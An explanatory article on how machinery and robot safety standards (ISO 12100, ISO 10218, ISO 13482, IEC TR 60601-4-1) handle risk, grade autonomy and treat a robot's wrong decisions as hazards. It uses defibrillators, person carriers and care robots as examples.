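# How robot safety standards treat risk from a robot's own decisions, and what they offer for grading AI agents by autonomy

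## How machinery safety standards work and which of them cover robots

Robot safety standards set out how to design, build and install robots so that they don't injure people. The best known come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. An ISO committee drafts the text, which becomes an International Standard if at least 75% of the votes cast by member bodies are in favor. ISO sells the finished texts (the one on personal care robots costs 204 Swiss francs) and gives away only previews, which usually end after the definitions and the first clauses. People who haven't bought the standards therefore know many of the later clauses only from technical reports, laws and papers.

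Robot safety standards belong to a larger family of standards that covers all kinds of machinery. The top-level standard is ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), which sets out the basic concepts and a method for assessing risk. ISO calls it a type A standard. A type B standard covers one safety matter for many kinds of machine. Type B1 standards cover aspects such as safety distances, surface temperature or noise, and type B2 standards cover safeguards such as guards, interlocks and two-hand controls. A type C standard gives detailed requirements for one machine or group of machines. ISO's standards for industrial robots and personal care robots are all type C.

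Where a type C standard differs from a type A or type B standard, the type C standard takes precedence. A rule written for all machines will fit some of them badly, and the committee that knows one kind of machine is in the best position to correct it. For example, ISO 12100 excludes damage to domestic animals and property. The standard for personal care robots includes both where appropriate, which makes sense for robots that work in homes. Under the 2025 standards for industrial robots, type C provisions take precedence only for machines designed and built to the type C standard.

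ISO standards are voluntary, but European bodies adopt ISO's robot standards as European Standards and, according to Ireland's standards body NSAI (2025), harmonise them with EU machinery law where that law applies. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a manufacturer who follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities take the machine to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Only cited standards have this effect, according to the catalogue entry for NSAI's *Safety of machinery* (2010).

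### From hazard to residual risk

When a robot arm loads metal parts into a lathe, the moving arm is a hazard, which ISO defines as a potential source of harm, meaning physical injury or damage to health. A worker who reaches in to clear a jam is in a hazardous situation, a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard. If the arm swings and breaks the worker's wrist, the strike is a hazardous event and the broken wrist is the harm. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how probable it is.

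A hazard can exist even when a machine is working correctly, as with a moving robot arm. ISO distinguishes hazards that are present throughout the machine's intended use, such as dangerous moving parts or high temperature, from hazards that appear unexpectedly, such as an unintended start-up or a fragment flying off when something breaks.

With these terms in place, ISO requires the designer to take five steps in a fixed order:

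1. Determine the limits of the machine. These include its intended use, which ISO ties to the manufacturer's instructions, and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the designer did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can bring about. A worker who props a gate open to save time is an obvious case. The limits also cover the space the machine needs and its working life.
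2. Identify the hazards and the hazardous situations that go with them. People set machines up, clean them and repair them as well as operate them, so the search has to cover the relevant phases of the machine's life.
3. Estimate the risk for each hazard and each hazardous situation: the likely severity of the harm and its probability.
4. Evaluate the risk and decide whether it needs reducing.
5. Eliminate the hazard, or reduce the risk with protective measures.

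The first four steps make up the risk assessment, and the fifth is risk reduction. The designer may have to repeat the steps several times, because a protective measure can create a new hazard (a gate can trap fingers, for example). ISO also assumes that a hazard on a machine will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes a protective measure, so a lack of past accidents is no reason to leave a hazard alone.

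ISO asks for the greatest practicable risk reduction and lists four considerations in order of preference: the machine's safety over its whole life, its ability to do its job, its ease of use, and its cost. "Adequate" risk reduction must at least satisfy the law and take account of the current state of the art. ISO therefore notes that a design acceptable at one time may become unjustifiable once technology allows an equivalent machine with lower risk.

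Designers must apply protective measures in a set order and may not start with the cheapest. The first is inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or lowers the risk by changing the machine itself, without guards or protective devices. For the lathe arm, this could mean a lighter arm, a lower top speed, or a layout with no gap in which the arm could crush a hand. The second is safeguarding, for hazards that design cannot reasonably eliminate and risks that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Examples are a fence with an interlocked gate and a light curtain that stops the arm when someone crosses it. The third is information for use, such as signs, signals and the instruction handbook.

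The order puts first the measures that depend least on equipment working or people acting correctly. A slow, light arm stays slow and light whatever anybody does, a light curtain has to work at the moment someone needs it, and a warning sign protects only a worker who reads it and acts on it. ISO also counts measures taken by the user, such as training, safe working procedures and protective equipment, but it prefers measures taken at the design stage, which "usually prove more effective". The risk that remains after all these measures is called the residual risk.

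ISO calls a function of a machine a safety function if its failure can immediately increase the risk. The interlock on the gate is one, because if it fails, the arm keeps moving while a person walks in. The arm's parts counter is not a safety function, since its failure only makes the factory lose track of its output. Robot standards grade how reliably a safety function must work.

### The robot standards in December 2026

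Factory robots fall under ISO 10218. ISO published the current edition in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The standard has two parts because a robot arm on its own is an unfinished machine. Part 1 (ISO 10218-1, *Robotics*, 2025) covers the robot as "partly completed machinery" and mainly concerns its manufacturer. Part 2 (ISO 10218-2, *Robotics*, 2025) covers the robot application, which is the finished installation of the arm with its gripper or tool, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding equipment. The application becomes a robot cell once safeguards protect the people around it, according to *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) by Roberta Nelson Shea, convenor of the working group responsible for the standard. These safeguards can be fences, scanners,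 light curtains or the robot's own safety functions.

Both parts assume a workplace that keeps the public out and admits only working adults. Part 2 does not cover medical, military or household uses, or the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. In the United States, a separate series, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reported its completion in September 2026.

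Countries are replacing the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 on different schedules. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British version of Part 1, is identical to the ISO text and already lists its 2011 predecessor as withdrawn, while Nelson Shea expected the older edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027. She says the 2011 text required only a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20.

The 2025 edition also incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on work in which people and robots share a space. Manufacturers had long sold arms for such work as "collaborative robots". ISO deliberately avoids the term because collaboration relates to the application and not to the robot alone, so only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. The same introduction gives the example of handling a small hot metal bolt and handling a large box of paper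 tissues, which are the same kind of task but carry different risks because the bolt can burn and the tissues are harmless. An arm that can safely bump into a worker is no longer safe to bump into when it carries the bolt. The safety functions that allow close work may also be in the robot, in an external protective device, or in both, which is another reason a label on the arm cannot establish that an application is safe. Nelson Shea adds that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a standard of its own.

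Outside the factory, ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servant robots, which move around and handle objects or exchange information with people; physical assistant robots, such as non-medical exoskeletons; and person carriers. It excludes toys, flying robots, medical devices and anything faster than 20 km/h. Users may be of any age or capability, and a robot's whole purpose can be the physical contact with people that factory fences exist to prevent.

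ISO last confirmed this standard in 2020 and now marks it as due for revision. A draft second edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), went out for a vote between August and November 2024. Its new subject is service robots in both personal and professional use. The draft drops person carriers, gives wearable robots their own chapter, adds requirements on cybersecurity and on robots that ride in lifts, and narrows the scope to primarily human safety. Most of its hazard clauses follow the order of risk reduction, with headings for safe design, safeguards and information, followed by one for verification and validation. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Robotics* shows that the text was registered as a final draft on 24 July 2025 and lists it as "Not Published", so the 2014 edition remains current.

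ISO is also planning ISO 25874, which it describes as a type B1 standard with safety requirements shared by service and industrial robotics. The scope is a little puzzling because it excludes industrial robotics covered by ISO 10218 and service robotics covered by ISO 13482. Presumably the aim is to include robots that neither standard covers, though the published scope does not explain this. The work is at an early stage. The committee began studying a second working draft on 21 April 2026, and a committee draft, a draft standard and a final draft would normally still follow.

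The parent standard, ISO 12100, is itself under revision. The second draft of the new edition failed its vote in October 2025, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. A further draft, which the German standards body DIN lists as *Safety of machinery* (2026), was open for public comment until 14 September 2026. The delay is awkward because the committees want the new text to match the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 (Intertek, 2025). For now, the 2010 edition remains current, and the robot standards refer to it.

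### When the source of harm is a choice

Many of these concepts come from experience with moving parts, heat, electricity and components that break. The definition of failure in ISO 12100 reflects that history. A failure is the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and a note adds that the concept does not apply to items consisting only of software.

Suppose a servant robot in a kitchen is asked to bring someone a glass of water but picks up a glass of clear cleaning fluid. It moves slowly, grips gently, avoids the furniture and hands over the glass. A speed limit or a fence would not have helped. The robot's motors, brakes and sensors might all be working properly, although one could still call this a malfunction, since the robot did not do what its owner wanted.

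A robot's wrong choice fits the definition of a hazard because it is a potential source of harm. ISO 13482 tells designers to consider wrong decisions when they look for hazards. China takes a different approach in one of its first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. That standard covers decision-making and planning, and *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京日报, reports that it requires at least 95% accuracy in extracting and combining information. This requirement measures how well the robot performs but doesn't address what happens to people affected by the remaining errors.

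Under the five steps, a designer who names a robot's wrong choice as a hazard must also estimate how likely that choice is and how badly it could hurt someone, and then find a measure that lowers the risk. For a crushing hazard, engineers can draw on decades of accident data and a catalogue of guards. It is less clear what they can do when the source of harm is a choice.

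## What the standards mean by autonomy

A robot can make a wrong decision only if people have left that decision to it. Robot standards cover this under the term autonomy, which ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines as the ability to carry out intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". ISO also defines a robot as a programmed mechanism "with a degree of autonomy" that moves around, handles objects or positions them.

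A robot vacuum cleaner that turns left at a chair leg has autonomy in this sense, and so does a care robot that works out whether an old man lying on the floor has fallen or is exercising. The care robot's decision is much harder, and a mistake could kill the man, but ISO's definition includes neither difficulty nor stakes. It also doesn't specify who sets the goal. The word "intended" implies that somebody chose the task, but that could be the manufacturer, the owner or, if the robot breaks a vague instruction into steps, partly the robot.

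In a note to a draft of the vocabulary, ISO adds that people can evaluate the degree of autonomy in a particular application by the quality of decision-making and by independence. The first criterion takes the choice itself into account, but a robot can score high on one criterion and low on the other. A robot that decides well under constant supervision could therefore get about the same grade as one that decides badly without supervision.

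### Automation, capability and authority

ISO's definition requires a robot to act on its current state and sensing, so a machine that runs through a fixed programme regardless of its surroundings is automatic but not autonomous. The review *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions* illustrates the difference with two powered surgical staplers. Johnson & Johnson's Echelon fires when the surgeon activates it. Medtronic's Signia first measures the tissue between its blades and doesn't fire if the tissue is too thick or too thin. By the review's definition, only the Signia acts autonomously, because it interprets data before it acts.

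This requirement is easy to meet, since a thermostat also compares a reading with a limit. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for electrical equipment and often works with ISO. Its *Medical electrical equipment* (2017) advises against using "automatic" for any degree of autonomy because the usage is so muddled. It defines "autonomous" as having full autonomy but recommends care with that word too, because people use it for any high degree of autonomy without specifying what counts as high.

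A robot's capability is separate from its autonomy. The da Vinci system, the best-known surgical robot, makes very fine movements inside a patient's body, but the surgeon controls all of them. The system can smooth out a hand tremor but does not plan any motion of its own (Chinzei, 2019, *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*). It has so little autonomy that it barely counts as a robot under ISO's definition. The first international safety standard for surgical robots, written by a project that Kiyoyuki Chinzei led, avoids the term "surgical robot", partly to emphasise that the equipment assists surgeons and does not replace them.

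Authority is what people permit a machine to do. A hospital delivery robot may be able to open the medicine store even though the hospital's rules forbid it. Autonomy in practice depends on both capability and authority, because a robot acts alone only if it is able to and somebody lets it. Authority is easier to change. A hospital can withdraw permission in a minute by changing a setting, but the robot is still able to open the store and could do so if somebody got the setting wrong.

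For clinical robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting separately what the robot can sense, plan or execute, what the AI can recommend, and how far the work can proceed without continuous human input. It also recommends reporting who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable. The paper's reason is that a single autonomy label can hide important differences between systems. ISO's definition mostly covers the third item, the absence of continuous input.

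### Operating modes for personal care robots

ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, sorts autonomy by operating mode. According to ISO's guidelines on applying the standard (ISO, 2019), a person interacts with the robot very rarely in autonomous mode, for example while a servant robot tidies up or prepares drinks on its own. In semi-autonomous mode, the user and the robot interact frequently, but the user controls the robot only indirectly. In ISO's example, the rider of a person carrier (a small vehicle for one or a few people) controls the general direction of travel while the robot avoids obstacles and keeps its balance.

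One machine can have several degrees of autonomy at once. The robot in this example fully controls its balance, because no rider could make the corrections fast enough, but it does not choose the destination. Obstacle avoidance falls in between. If the rider steers towards a wall, either the rider's command or the robot's avoidance must take priority, and calling the robot "semi-autonomous" doesn't specify which.

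ISO distinguishes the two modes by how often a person interacts with the robot. This can mislead, because someone who approves one critical step an hour may have more control over what happens than someone who constantly nudges a joystick while the robot corrects every nudge.

The 2024 draft of the new edition has four modes: autonomous, semi-autonomous, manual and maintenance. ISO defines autonomous mode as one in which the robot "accomplishes its assigned mission without direct human intervention". The word "assigned" makes clear that the mission comes from outside the robot. The draft's example, a service robot waiting for a command, is less helpful because it puts an idle robot in the same mode as one cooking dinner. The draft no longer covers person carriers, the clearest example of semi-autonomous operation.

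A mode describes how a robot is running at a given time. Designers need to know the mode to decide which controls and safeguards must be active, but it does not grade the robot's autonomy. ISO's guidelines describe autonomy in personal care robots as "still considerably low" and often limited to simple decisions. They leave it to the manufacturer, who is fully responsible for the robot's autonomous actions, to judge which decisions the robot can safely make alone.

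### How IEC grades the autonomy of medical equipment

Among these documents, only IEC TR 60601-4-1, IEC's technical report on medical equipment, grades autonomy. It grew out of work on ISO 13482, the personal care robot standard begun in 2006. The group writing that standard recognised that medical robots would need attention too, and ISO set up a study group on them in 2009. A joint ISO and IEC working group first met in 2011, and the report appeared in 2017. IEC lists its contents as stable until 2028.

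IEC concluded that all medical robots have a degree of autonomy, but that plenty of ordinary medical equipment does too. The working group had hoped that autonomy would distinguish robots from other equipment. Because it doesn't, IEC wrote the report for all medical equipment with a degree of autonomy, whether or not it is a robot.

The report divides any task into four functions:

- **Monitor:** take in the state of the patient, the equipment and the surroundings.
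- **Generate options:** work out what actions are possible.
- **Select:** choose one of them.
- **Execute:** carry it out.

For each function, the designer asks whether a person performs it, the machine performs it, or they share it. The more of this work the machine does, the higher its degree of autonomy. This approach adds a good deal to ISO's definition because it shows who or what makes each choice. A machine that only carries out someone else's decisions can still fail, but one that also selects what to do can choose wrongly even when every part works.

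The division resembles one in a 2004 paper by the human-factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley on how automation affects the people who supervise it. IEC's annex on the four functions also applies the approach of Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for unmanned vehicles and sensors. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007) discusses the framework's use in military, homeland security and manufacturing settings.

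ALFUS rates a system on three axes: its independence from people, the complexity of its environment and the complexity of its mission. Each axis runs from 1 to 10 (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022, *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*). The vacuum cleaner and the care robot might both score high on independence, but the care robot would score far higher on mission complexity. ALFUS therefore covers difficulty, which ISO's definition leaves out, but it has no axis for how much harm a mistake would do.

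IEC offers three methods for turning the four functions into a grade. The descriptive method assigns the equipment a verbal category according to who performs each function. The binary method records a yes or no for each function, which allows sixteen patterns. The weighted method scores each function separately and can register partial autonomy within it. As Chinzei points out, IEC provides no way to convert grades between methods, so equipment rated "high autonomy" under one method may not be rated high under another.

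*Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* (2023) adapts the scheme to robots that steer instruments through blood vessels and other passages in the body. For each level of autonomy, it names the agent that performs each function, which can be a human operator, a path-planning system or the robot arm. The levels range from 0, where the operator does everything, to 4, where no human intervenes. In between, a path planner can generate the route while the operator supervises the robot and approves or overrides its actions. Nagy and Haidegger use a simpler scale for surgery, from 0 to 5, derived from the levels of driving automation.

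Some engineers reject grading altogether. In the aviation magazine article *Coming to Terms*, Newman (2020) argues that an actor either performs a task autonomously or is supervised, so scales such as ALFUS are unsound. This is reasonable for a single, narrowly defined task, but most jobs consist of many tasks, and a machine can do some of them alone and others under supervision. The binary method applies something like Newman's view to each function and still yields a range of results for the whole machine.

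### The defibrillator, function by function

IEC works through six examples, among them an exoskeleton, a machine that reshapes bone and a radiotherapy system. The last is the automated external defibrillator (AED), the device in railway stations and offices that gives an electric shock to a person whose heart has stopped pumping. IEC classifies external defibrillators with the descriptive method. Going by how the devices work, the four functions divide like this:

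| Function | Manual defibrillator | Semi-automatic AED | Fully automatic AED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the heart rhythm | Clinician, reading a trace on the screen | Machine | Machine |
| Generate options (shock or no shock, and how strong) | Clinician | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Clinician | Machine, though the rescuer can decline to press the button | Machine |
| Execute | Clinician sets off the shock | Machine charges, rescuer presses the button | Machine |

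Autonomy increases most between the manual defibrillator and the semi-automatic one. A rescuer using a semi-automatic device still presses the button, but usually knows nothing about heart rhythms and follows the device's spoken advice. The fully automatic device differs only in that it delivers the shock without a button press.

The grade depends heavily on the method. Suppose a designer scores the machine's share of each function from 0 to 1 and takes the average. The semi-automatic AED gets 1 for monitoring, generating and selecting, and perhaps 0.5 for executing, which makes 0.875. A yes-or-no record has no room for the half. If the designer counts execution as human because a human presses the button, the AED gets three out of four, or 0.75. If the designer counts it as the machine's because the machine produces the shock, the semi-automatic AED gets the same full marks as the fully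 automatic one. (These numbers are only an illustration and not IEC's own scores.)

None of these scores reflects the purpose of the button press. Before pressing, the rescuer checks that nobody is touching the patient, because the shock could injure anyone who is, and the heart-rhythm analysis does not cover that. The rescuer's small remaining share of the task is therefore an important safeguard for bystanders, although it contributes almost nothing to assessing the patient's heart.

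### Whether more autonomy means more risk

IEC assigns no risk level to any degree of autonomy, because it does not assume that a machine becomes more dangerous as people hand more decisions to it. Clause 4.3 of its report covers how degree of autonomy relates to risk, but IEC's free preview ends before that clause, so its content is known second hand. Chinzei calls it one of the report's most important messages that the two are not linked, so a higher degree of autonomy does not necessarily mean higher risk, nor a lower degree lower risk.

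IEC's introduction lists a lower overall level of risk among nine reasons for giving medical equipment a degree of autonomy. Others include faster reactions, more consistent procedures and the ability to handle more complex data. These are possible benefits, and IEC gives no measurements showing that autonomy usually produces them.

The defibrillator shows that autonomy can reduce risk, and that the effect depends on whom the machine replaces. An untrained bystander with a manual device can't read the heart trace, and might shock a heart that is beating normally or fail to shock one that needs it. Letting the machine decide removes most of that risk. The gain is much smaller for an experienced cardiologist, and waiting for the machine's analysis might even delay the shock.

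A remotely controlled crane has almost no autonomy. A worker watches the load, decides where it should go and presses buttons on a handset to make the crane move it. If the load is a ten-tonne steel beam and the worker presses the wrong button, somebody can die. A device that weighs the load and prevents the crane from lifting too much would give the crane a small share of monitoring and selecting, and would make it safer.

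A robot lawn mower performs all four functions for hours while its owner is out. Its decisions are simple, such as turning round at the edge of the lawn. ISO's guidelines class it as a household robot, and the 2024 draft leaves it to a separate appliance standard. The main hazard is the blade, which an ordinary mower also has. The risk depends on how well the housing covers the blade, whether the blade stops when somebody lifts the mower, and who is on the grass. With the same degree of autonomy, the same mower can hardly hurt anyone on an empty, fenced lawn but is a serious danger in a nursery school garden while children are playing.

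One could object that a crane and a mower differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. Cranes are dangerous because they lift heavy things, and nobody claims that autonomy is the only source of risk. But the defibrillator, at least for untrained users, also counts against the narrower claim that a given machine becomes riskier as it takes over more functions, everything else being equal. Each function that passes to the machine removes a chance for a person to catch the machine's mistake, but also a chance for the person to make one. Which effect is larger depends on the case.

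A fully automatic AED poses more risk to bystanders than a semi-automatic one because it doesn't wait for the rescuer to check that everyone is clear. Somebody still holding the patient's arm might get a shock. Electricity is a hazard in both devices, but the fully automatic one adds another way for it to reach a person. Chinzei reports a general finding from IEC's work that a degree of autonomy does not introduce a new hazard but can introduce new sources of hazardous situations. This fits medical equipment well, but it is less obvious for the servant robot that hands someone cleaning fluid, where either the fluid or the robot's choice could be considered the hazard.

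Chinzei's main example of such a source is an operator who loses track of what the machine is doing. Someone who only supervises tends to know less about the current situation than someone doing the work, and may have to take over within seconds. IEC points to the airline industry, where companies often introduced autonomy to reduce risk, but it became a major contributor to some fatal accidents. Its report therefore has guidance on operators' awareness, reaction time and ability to detect the machine's errors. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, fault IEC for concentrating solely on technical metrics and neglecting the interaction between people and robots. That criticism seems rather harsh given this guidance.

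Lee and colleagues also looked at how a regulator treats autonomy in practice. They identified 49 surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and graded them on their own five-level scale. They put 42 at level 1, where the surgeon has continuous control; four at level 2, where the robot performs preprogrammed actions for a specific task; and three at level 3, where it can generate a plan for the individual patient. None reached level 4 or 5. The FDA places all 49 in the same class, moderate risk.

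This is weak evidence that the robots are equally risky. The class follows a precedent from 1993, when the FDA cleared a robotic endoscope holder. The review also searched databases covering clearance routes that high-risk devices do not normally take. At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon must still review and decide which automated actions to carry out, so no robot in the sample makes those decisions alone. Lee and colleagues want regulators to consider autonomy levels, but they acknowledge that the levels cannot fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure. For example, one of the three level 3 robots mills bone for knee and hip surgery, and another harvests hair follicles for transplants.

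## The wrong decision as a hazard in the personal care robot standard

A robot's degree of autonomy shows who makes a choice, but not what happens if the choice is wrong. *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482, 2014) covers wrong choices in clause 5.12, "Hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". It is one of 15 clauses on particular hazards; others cover battery charging, static electricity and poor durability.

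Theo Jacobs, a technical expert on ISO's robotics committee, wrote in euRobotics' *Standardisation Newsletter* in 2017 that clauses such as this one were unique in machinery safety. He explained that the working group added them because personal care robots work right next to their users and generally have high autonomy. The clause is less unusual now that ISO (2021) has published a technical report on including machine learning hazards in the risk assessment of machinery in general. That report covers only machines designed to act within specific limits, and excludes any that can exceed them with unpredictable effects.

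### What the clause requires

Under clause 5.12, a robot meant to make autonomous decisions must be designed to keep "wrong decisions and incorrect actions" from creating an unacceptable risk of harm. ISO's free preview ends before this clause, but *Towards a Legal and Ethical Framework for Personal Care Robots* (Fosch Villaronga, 2017) quotes its main sentence.

ISO limits only the risk of harm from wrong decisions and does not require the robot always to decide correctly. A servant robot that brings the wrong book every third time would comply, but one that hands over cleaning fluid instead of water once in a thousand glasses almost certainly would not. Under a minimum accuracy requirement, like the 95% in China's humanoid robot standard, the first robot would fail and the second would pass.

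A designer can make a wrong decision less likely or limit the harm it can do. According to BSI's consumer guide *Robots at your service*, the standard sets requirements for both. BSI gives the example of a person carrier, which should make sure its passenger is sitting correctly before it moves off, and should stop where the passenger can safely get off.

Suppose the carrier relies on a pressure sensor in the seat. A heavy shopping bag or someone perched on the edge can press on the sensor much as a properly seated person does. The designer can make the decision more reliable by adding a camera and a seat-belt switch, and letting the carrier move off only when all three indicate that a person is seated. The designer could also limit the harm from a wrong decision by making the carrier creep forward for the first two metres and stop if the weight on the seat shifts.

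To see how these measures combine, suppose a fleet of 1,000 carriers each sets off 40 times a day, making 40,000 such decisions in total. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, and one wrong start in five injures somebody, the fleet causes 0.8 injuries a day. Reducing wrong decisions to one in 100,000 lowers this to 0.08, or about one injury every 12 days. Starting slowly has the same effect if it cuts injuries from one wrong start in five to one in fifty. Both measures together reduce injuries to about one every four months, provided the extra sensors don't mainly remove errors that were harmless anyway.

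A limit on the effects of a wrong decision is usually easier to verify than the reliability of the decision itself. An engineer can measure the carrier's speed over its first two metres in an afternoon. Showing that a decision goes wrong only once in 100,000 times takes a huge number of trials, and the trials have to resemble what passengers really do.

Choosing where to stop is harder, because a low speed does not protect a passenger who steps off into traffic. The designer might do better to take this decision away from the robot. BSI lists transport between predefined locations among the tasks of personal care robots. If a person has checked each location beforehand, the carrier only has to reach it. This also makes the carrier less useful, since it can't drop anyone at a friend's door.

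The designer also has to consider which mistake is worse. A carrier that wrongly detects that its passenger isn't sitting properly stays where it is, so a cautious setting prevents injuries but causes some delays. However, staying put is dangerous when the corridor is filling with smoke.

Before reducing any of these risks, designers have to think of the wrong decisions a robot could make. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, describes a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst considers each command a controller can give and asks what would happen if it were missing, unsafe in the circumstances, badly timed, out of order or applied for the wrong length of time. For the carrier, this might reveal a failure to stop at the destination, a start with the passenger half standing, a door that opens before the carrier has stopped,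 and a door that closes too soon. The analyst then traces each failure to possible causes, such as delayed feedback or an incorrect model of the surroundings. The method cannot guarantee that the analyst's own model is complete.

### Who answers for the decision

In its guidelines on applying the standard, ISO (2019) describes the autonomy of personal care robots as low. This is odd because Jacobs says it is generally high, especially as the same working group prepared the standard and the guidelines. Perhaps Jacobs was comparing these robots with factory arms that repeat a program, while ISO was comparing them with human carers.

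ISO holds the manufacturer fully responsible for what the robot does on its own because the robot has low autonomy. The robot cannot be responsible for its actions, and the user is not responsible for harm from an autonomous decision as long as they operate the robot as intended. ISO refers manufacturers to clause 5.12 for help in judging which decisions to leave to the robot.

Responsibility for the risk assessment can pass from the manufacturer to someone else. For example, if a hospital alters a household robot's software so that the robot can do a medical task, ISO expects the hospital to carry out a new assessment, because the change goes beyond the limits the manufacturer specified.

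These guidelines are not law, and a court could divide the blame differently. But BSI points out that after a serious incident, a court could use the standard as a benchmark of best practice, even against a company that never claimed to follow it.

ISO reasons that the manufacturer is fully responsible because the robot decides so little, which leaves it unclear who should be responsible when a robot decides a great deal. ISO expected robots to make more complex decisions and wrote that the relevant clause was therefore likely to grow in later editions.

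### One line in 77

Tsymbal and Svirzhevskyi (2025) used the standard to write a questionnaire for risk assessors in *Дослідження рівня безпеки та оцінка ризиків роботів для особистого догляду* ("Safety level research and risk assessment of personal care robots"). The questionnaire has 77 lines, each with the origin of a hazard and its possible consequences. Sixteen concern batteries and energy, and eleven concern instability, such as tipping over or rolling away. Only line 72 is about autonomous action, which it describes as harmful actions while performing tasks.

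Most lines list particular injuries, such as burns or crushing, but line 72 lists only "other hazards". This is reasonable because a wrong decision has no typical injury. A robot that picks the wrong glass may poison someone, while one that moves off at the wrong moment may throw someone to the floor. Tsymbal and Svirzhevskyi published ratings for 11 risks on three robots: a mobile assistant with a gripping arm, a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair, and a wearable walking robot. The risks included power failure, static discharge and water, but not autonomous decisions.

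Counting lines is a crude measure, since a single line can cover every decision a robot makes. But the standard's table of contents gives a similar impression. Clause 5.12 starts on page 33 and the next clause on page 34, while the clause on robot motion takes up about eight pages.

In the 2024 draft, ISO keeps the clause as 4.12 and shortens the heading to "Autonomous decisions and actions". Like most hazard clauses in the draft, it ends with a subheading on verification and validation, so checking the robot's decisions is a separate task. ISO also has a technical report with tests for the reliability of autonomous decisions, according to BSI's *Robotics. Application of ISO 13482. Safety-related test methods*. The growth that ISO predicted in 2019 is hard to see, because the draft clause starts on page 34 and the next one starts on page 35. BSI's example would no longer apply, since the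 draft drops person carriers.

### What makes a decision wrong

An accident with an autonomous robot can come from a component fault or a wrong decision. If the carrier's seat sensor breaks and signals a passenger who isn't there, the cause is a component fault. The cause is a wrong decision if the sensor works but the software mistakes a shopping bag for a passenger. As a rough test, the decision was at fault if the accident would still have happened with every part replaced by an identical new one.

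Car makers have a standard for hazards of this kind, ISO (2022). It covers vehicle systems whose intended functions can cause hazardous behaviour even without the faults addressed in ISO's older standards on malfunctions. One example it gives is systems that rely on sensing their surroundings.

ISO 13482 covers navigation errors in their own clause, 5.16. A carrier may choose a good stopping place but stop two metres away from it because it has miscalculated its own position. Fosch Villaronga reports that ISO is concerned here with robots that enter forbidden areas or lose their stability, for instance by falling down stairs. Navigation errors are hard to separate from wrong decisions, because working out a position is also a kind of judgment. The distinction is still useful because a better map will fix a navigation error but won't correct a bad choice of stopping place.

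*Physical AI* also separates hazards caused by unsafe plans from those caused by delayed execution. If a carrier travelling at 6 km/h decides to brake at the right spot but the command reaches the brakes half a second late, the carrier goes about 80 cm too far, and a better decision would not prevent this.

A correct decision can also end badly. Suppose the carrier stops at a dry, well-lit kerb away from traffic, and a cyclist comes round the corner and hits the passenger. If the robot could not have detected the cyclist and had no better place to stop, it decided correctly, and the accident is part of the residual risk. Conversely, a carrier that moves off with its passenger standing has made a wrong decision even if the passenger keeps their balance. A manufacturer who counts only injuries will miss many wrong decisions that did no harm.

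The difficult cases depend on what the robot could have detected. A carrier without a downward-facing camera might stop beside an open manhole, and that could be the best choice given its information. But the designer left out the camera, and having fewer sensors should not make it easier to comply with clause 5.12. It makes more sense to judge the decision by what a robot properly equipped for its intended use would have detected. Fosch Villaronga discusses a similar case, in which a passenger falls into a manhole in the street. He thinks the developer might escape liability if the rules for the carrier restricted it to indoor use. If the carrier is allowed outside and can't detect such a hole, he wants the developer to revise the carrier's obstacle detection.

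### Harm without force

The main sentence of clause 5.12 can apply even when the robot touches no one. Assistive robots such as the Care-O-bot remind people to take their medicine and alert them when they have left the oven on. Menon explains in *Considering human/machine interactions* that the robot does not turn off the oven itself, because its designers follow the principle of reablement, which means supporting people to do things rather than doing things for them. The alert therefore protects people only if the user acts on it.

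Menon uses the term social credibility for how well a robot follows the social norms of its surroundings, such as norms about how often to interrupt and how close to come. A user who is tired of being offered drinks may start to ignore the robot or switch it off, and then miss an alert about the oven. The user could be badly burned even though the robot exerted no force and none of the earlier interruptions was dangerous in itself.

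This seems to be a case of wrong decisions under clause 5.12. The robot chose when to interrupt without anyone confirming it, and its choices made physical harm more likely. The case is awkward for a risk assessment, however, because the harm comes from a long series of decisions and from the user's reaction to them. The questionnaire by Tsymbal and Svirzhevskyi includes a similar problem, so many false alarms that users ignore or disable them, but lists it under poor user interface design. Unlike those alarms, the Care-O-bot's reminders could all be correct and still be too many.

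Menon suggests that the robot should hold back when its credibility drops below a threshold, for example by skipping or delaying alerts that don't matter for safety, approaching more slowly or lowering its volume. This makes the robot slightly less useful but gives the important alerts a better chance of being heeded. However, the robot must then decide which alerts are important, and it could get that wrong too. Skipping the offer of a drink is harmless for most people but not for a frail person in a heatwave. An oven that switches itself off would limit the damage without relying on the robot's judgment or the user's patience, though it would somewhat hinder reablement.

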